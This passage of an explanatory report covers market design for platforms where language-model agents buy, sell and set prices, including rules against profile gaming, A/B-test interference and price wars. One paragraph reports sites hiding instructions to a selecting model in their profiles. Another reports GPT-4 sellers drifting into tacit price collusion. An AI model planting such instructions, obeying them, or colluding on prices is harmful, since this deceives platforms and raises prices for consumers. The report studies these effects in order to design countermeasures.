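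The agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave fast replies an advantage of 10 to 30 times over better offers. This would undermine the display rules discussed earlier, which rely on price cuts to win customers. If two sellers are on the page and a shopping agent is ten times as likely to accept the first offer as the second, the faster seller gets 91% of the sales and has little reason to lower its price. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully, but a platform would have to check each one.

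*Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests a hand-designed rule on participants that adapt over a longer period. In the simulation, a language model answers search requests by choosing which of 100 websites to consult, based on short profiles the sites write about themselves. Ten of the sites use a language model to rewrite their profiles to attract more requests. The simulation replays real requests over 60 active days.

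The rule has two parts. If a site's documents have helped to answer a similar request, the platform adds this evidence to the site's profile. The platform withdraws a site from the current request if the site has changed its profile and the model has already chosen it at least twice for comparable requests without citing any of its documents.

| | Quality of the sites chosen (0–100) | Exposure of the ten sites |
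|---|---|---|
| No site rewrites its profile | 51.91 | 5.11 |
| Ten sites rewrite, ordinary selection | 50.66 | 7.60 |
| Ten sites rewrite, evidence rule | 52.80 | 7.34 |

Rewriting raised the ten sites' exposure by almost half but made the choice of sites worse. The evidence rule more than reversed the loss in quality, and the sites kept 90% of their extra exposure. Under the rule, the share of profile claims that no past answer supported also fell by 44%, because a site now gained more from describing what it could deliver.

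Guo and colleagues report this as a welfare gain of 2.01 points. Rewriting had given up 1.25 points of quality for 2.49 points of exposure, so they value a point of exposure at about 0.5 points of quality. The rule raised quality by 2.14 points and lowered exposure by 0.26 points, a loss equivalent to 0.13 points of quality. Two further 60-day runs gave welfare gains of 1.31 and 1.58 points. In 30-day tests, the rule also ranked first with each of three language models.

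In some tests, sites hid instructions to the selecting model in their profiles. This was the most profitable strategy the researchers tried when there were no countermeasures, but it was no longer profitable once countermeasures were added. In the main experiments, sites doing ordinary rewriting could only add supported or unsupported claims, so the results do not rule out that cleverer profiles might work.

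In *LLM Economist*, the platform's rule is itself learned. A small language model acts as the planner and sets taxes for 100 simulated workers, which the same model also plays. At the start of each tax year, the planner reads a summary of incomes and past results and can move each of seven tax rates by up to 20 percentage points. The model's weights stay fixed, so the planner learns only from the text in its prompt.

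With tax years of 128 steps, the planner reached 90% of the highest possible welfare. With eight-step years, it had nearly 40 years to learn from but reached only 62%, because the workers had no time to adjust before the next tax change. Removing the prompt's instruction to settle on tax rates that had worked well lowered welfare in one test from 85% to 63% of the maximum. It is unclear whether the planner outperformed the Saez tax, because the paper's abstract reports an improvement and its introduction reports only similar welfare.

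### Collusion in one market, price wars in another

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, let language models set prices in a market with the logit demand that Calvano and colleagues used. The platform had no display rule. Two GPT-4 sellers, told only to earn as much as possible in the long run, were charging well above the competitive price within 300 rounds. The Q-learning sellers needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to do the same.

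Small changes to the instructions affected how far prices rose. Prices were lower when the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a rival usually brings more sales, but they stayed above the competitive level. The models' written plans also showed that trying to avoid a price war helped keep prices high. A regulator could therefore see the effects of collusion even if the instructions never mentioned it.

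Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, found almost the opposite. Five firms sell the same product for 365 simulated days, and each customer compares a few of them and buys from the cheapest. The researchers fixed the market's rules by hand. With customers comparing three firms, the results depended heavily on which model ran them:

| Model running all five firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Final price relative to unit cost |
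|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

The Gemini and GPT firms undercut one another until they were selling at a loss, and the survivors then raised prices. When customers compared all five firms, at least 65% of firms went bankrupt with every model, even when all of them had instructions to price above cost.

The market's settings contribute to this. Each day, the simulation charges every firm 2 units for overheads and taxes 5% of its cash. A firm that started with 500 units and sold nothing would go bankrupt after about 51 days, compared with 250 days without the tax. Each result also comes from only three runs. GPT 5.4's firms went bankrupt more often when three of the five were told to keep prices stable than when none were, which is hard to explain except by chance or a quirk of the model.

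The two studies suggest opposite advice for a platform. A rule that shows buyers more prices, or favours the cheapest seller, helps when sellers collude but could speed up a collapse when they undercut one another recklessly. The platform would need to know how its sellers behave, which could change when a software company updates its model.

*Agent Bazaar* also tests the false accounts discussed earlier, in a second market that sells used cars. One dishonest seller controls several of the twelve accounts and describes poor cars as good. When customers' votes push an account's reputation below 0.3, the seller replaces it with a new account, which starts at 0.8. With three false accounts, the dishonest seller got less than 5% of all revenue. With nine, it got 10% to 17%, depending on which model played the buyers. Buyers also became more cautious, and bids fell from about ten a round to six,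 so honest sellers lost business.

Karten and colleagues responded by training the participants with reinforcement learning. Their trained firm held its prices steady, and the survival rate of its untrained rivals rose from zero to 68%. A platform cannot rely on this solution, because it does not choose its sellers' software. It can change the market's rules, for example by giving new accounts a lower starting reputation. This would make replacing an account less attractive, but it would also hold back honest newcomers.

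### Stand-ins for people or future participants?

If the language models in these experiments stand in for people, researchers have to show that they behave like people, and the evidence so far is discouraging. The prompted shoppers mentioned earlier bought far more often than real ones. Using the same model for every simulated seller also removes much of the variety of a real market. For example, when one of five Gemini firms is inclined to sell below cost, the other four are too.

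If the future buyers and sellers will be language models, the models in a test do not need to behave like people, and a platform can test its rule on exact copies of its future participants. However, the results hold only for the models and instructions tested, and users will write their own instructions. A sensible test would use several models, mix them in one market, vary the prompts and save some models for a final check. The evidence rule worked with three models, so it passed part of this test.

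Language-model agents could also be much better than people at exploiting rules. An agent can read a platform's published terms, write its own simulation of the market and try thousands of strategies in an afternoon. Experiments that only ask agents to trade do not measure this ability, so testers should give them time, tools and an explicit instruction to profit from any weakness in the rules.

### Learned rules on real platforms

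Platforms already use learned rules on real customers and workers. The Taobao ranking and the courier allowances described earlier both did well in live tests.

*A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the largest documented cases, at the ride-hailing company Lyft. Lyft's system estimates in real time how much a driver is likely to earn after finishing a trip, and prefers matches that leave drivers where they will soon be useful. It can therefore assign a higher value to a trip that ends in a busy area than to one with the same fare that ends in a quiet suburb. After weeks of tests in most of its markets, Lyft estimated that the system added more than $30 million a year in revenue.

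These results show that reinforcement learning can improve a working platform. They provide less evidence about rules that give participants a strong reason to change their behaviour. Lyft's system learns from current data and can follow gradual changes, but it does not predict how drivers would respond to a new policy.

### Why an ordinary A/B test misleads

Companies usually evaluate a change with an A/B test, which applies it to a random half of users and compares them with the rest. This works if one user's treatment does not affect another's results, but competing sellers constantly affect one another.

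Suppose both sellers in the two-seller logit market charge 1.55. The platform cuts the fee for one seller, and that seller lowers its price to 1.45.

| | Share of consumers who buy from the first seller | Share who buy from the second |
|---|---|---|
| Neither gets the lower fee | 46.2% | 46.2% |
| Only the first seller gets it | 56.1% | 37.6% |
| Both get it and charge 1.45 | 47.4% | 47.4% |

In the test, the seller with the lower fee sells 49% more than the other. If the platform then gives everyone the lower fee, each seller's sales rise by only 2.6%. Nearly all of the measured gain comes from customers who switched from the other seller. Adding more sellers to the test would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

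Holtz and colleagues (2020) measured this error at Airbnb in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*. They ran two tests of a fee change at the same time, one assigning the new fee at random to individual listings and the other to whole groups of similar listings, which mostly compete with one another. They estimated that about a third of the effect in the first test came from competition between listings with different fees. This is a lower limit, because listings in different groups still compete to some extent.

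A platform can avoid most of this by changing the rule for a whole region at once, so that competing sellers face the same rule. But it has far fewer regions than sellers. Suppose it has 20 cities whose daily revenue varies by about 10% for unrelated reasons. Comparing ten cities with the other ten on one day gives an estimate with a standard error of 4.5%, which is too large to detect most realistic improvements.

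Switching each city back and forth between the two rules gives many more comparisons. Over 50 days, the 20 cities provide 1,000 city-days, and if these are independent, the standard error falls to about 0.6%. Lyft tested its system this way. Each period has to be long enough for the effects of the previous rule to fade, since drivers begin it wherever that rule sent them. Analysts often discard the first part of each period for this reason.

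### Slow responses

Switching between rules measures how people react within one period, but many strategic responses take longer. In the fee example, if a platform alternates daily between fees of 0.5 and 0.8 and the seller changes its price only once a month, the seller will set a price of 0.825, which suits the average fee of 0.65.

| Fee | Revenue measured in the test | Revenue if the fee is permanent |
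|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.088 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 0.140 | 0.080 |

In the test, the higher fee earns 60% more, although it would earn 36% less once the seller had adapted to it. The platform has made the same mistake as the designer who relied on old sales records, but in a randomised experiment on a live market.

In Baidu's trial of higher reserve prices, revenue took 10 to 20 days to drop back, so a one-week test would have made a temporary gain look permanent. Sellers take even longer to open false accounts, develop new products or leave the platform. Businesses that fake sales will invest in manipulating a new ranking only if they expect it to last.

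To measure such responses, a platform has to keep the new rule in some regions and the old one in others for months, while tracking revenue, prices, complaints, new accounts and departures. Because there are few regions to compare, a long regional trial can detect only fairly large effects. Switching quickly between the rules is better for testing small adjustments to dispatch, since drivers respond to those within minutes. For fees and rankings, a rough estimate of the long-run effect is more useful than a precise estimate of the effect on the first day.

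Even a long trial can mislead if participants know when it will end. Sellers may hurry to sell during a three-month fee cut, as the firms in Lucas's example hurried to buy equipment while a tax credit lasted, and they have little reason to build a business around a temporary fee. To learn how sellers respond to a permanent rule, a platform has to convince them that the rule will last.
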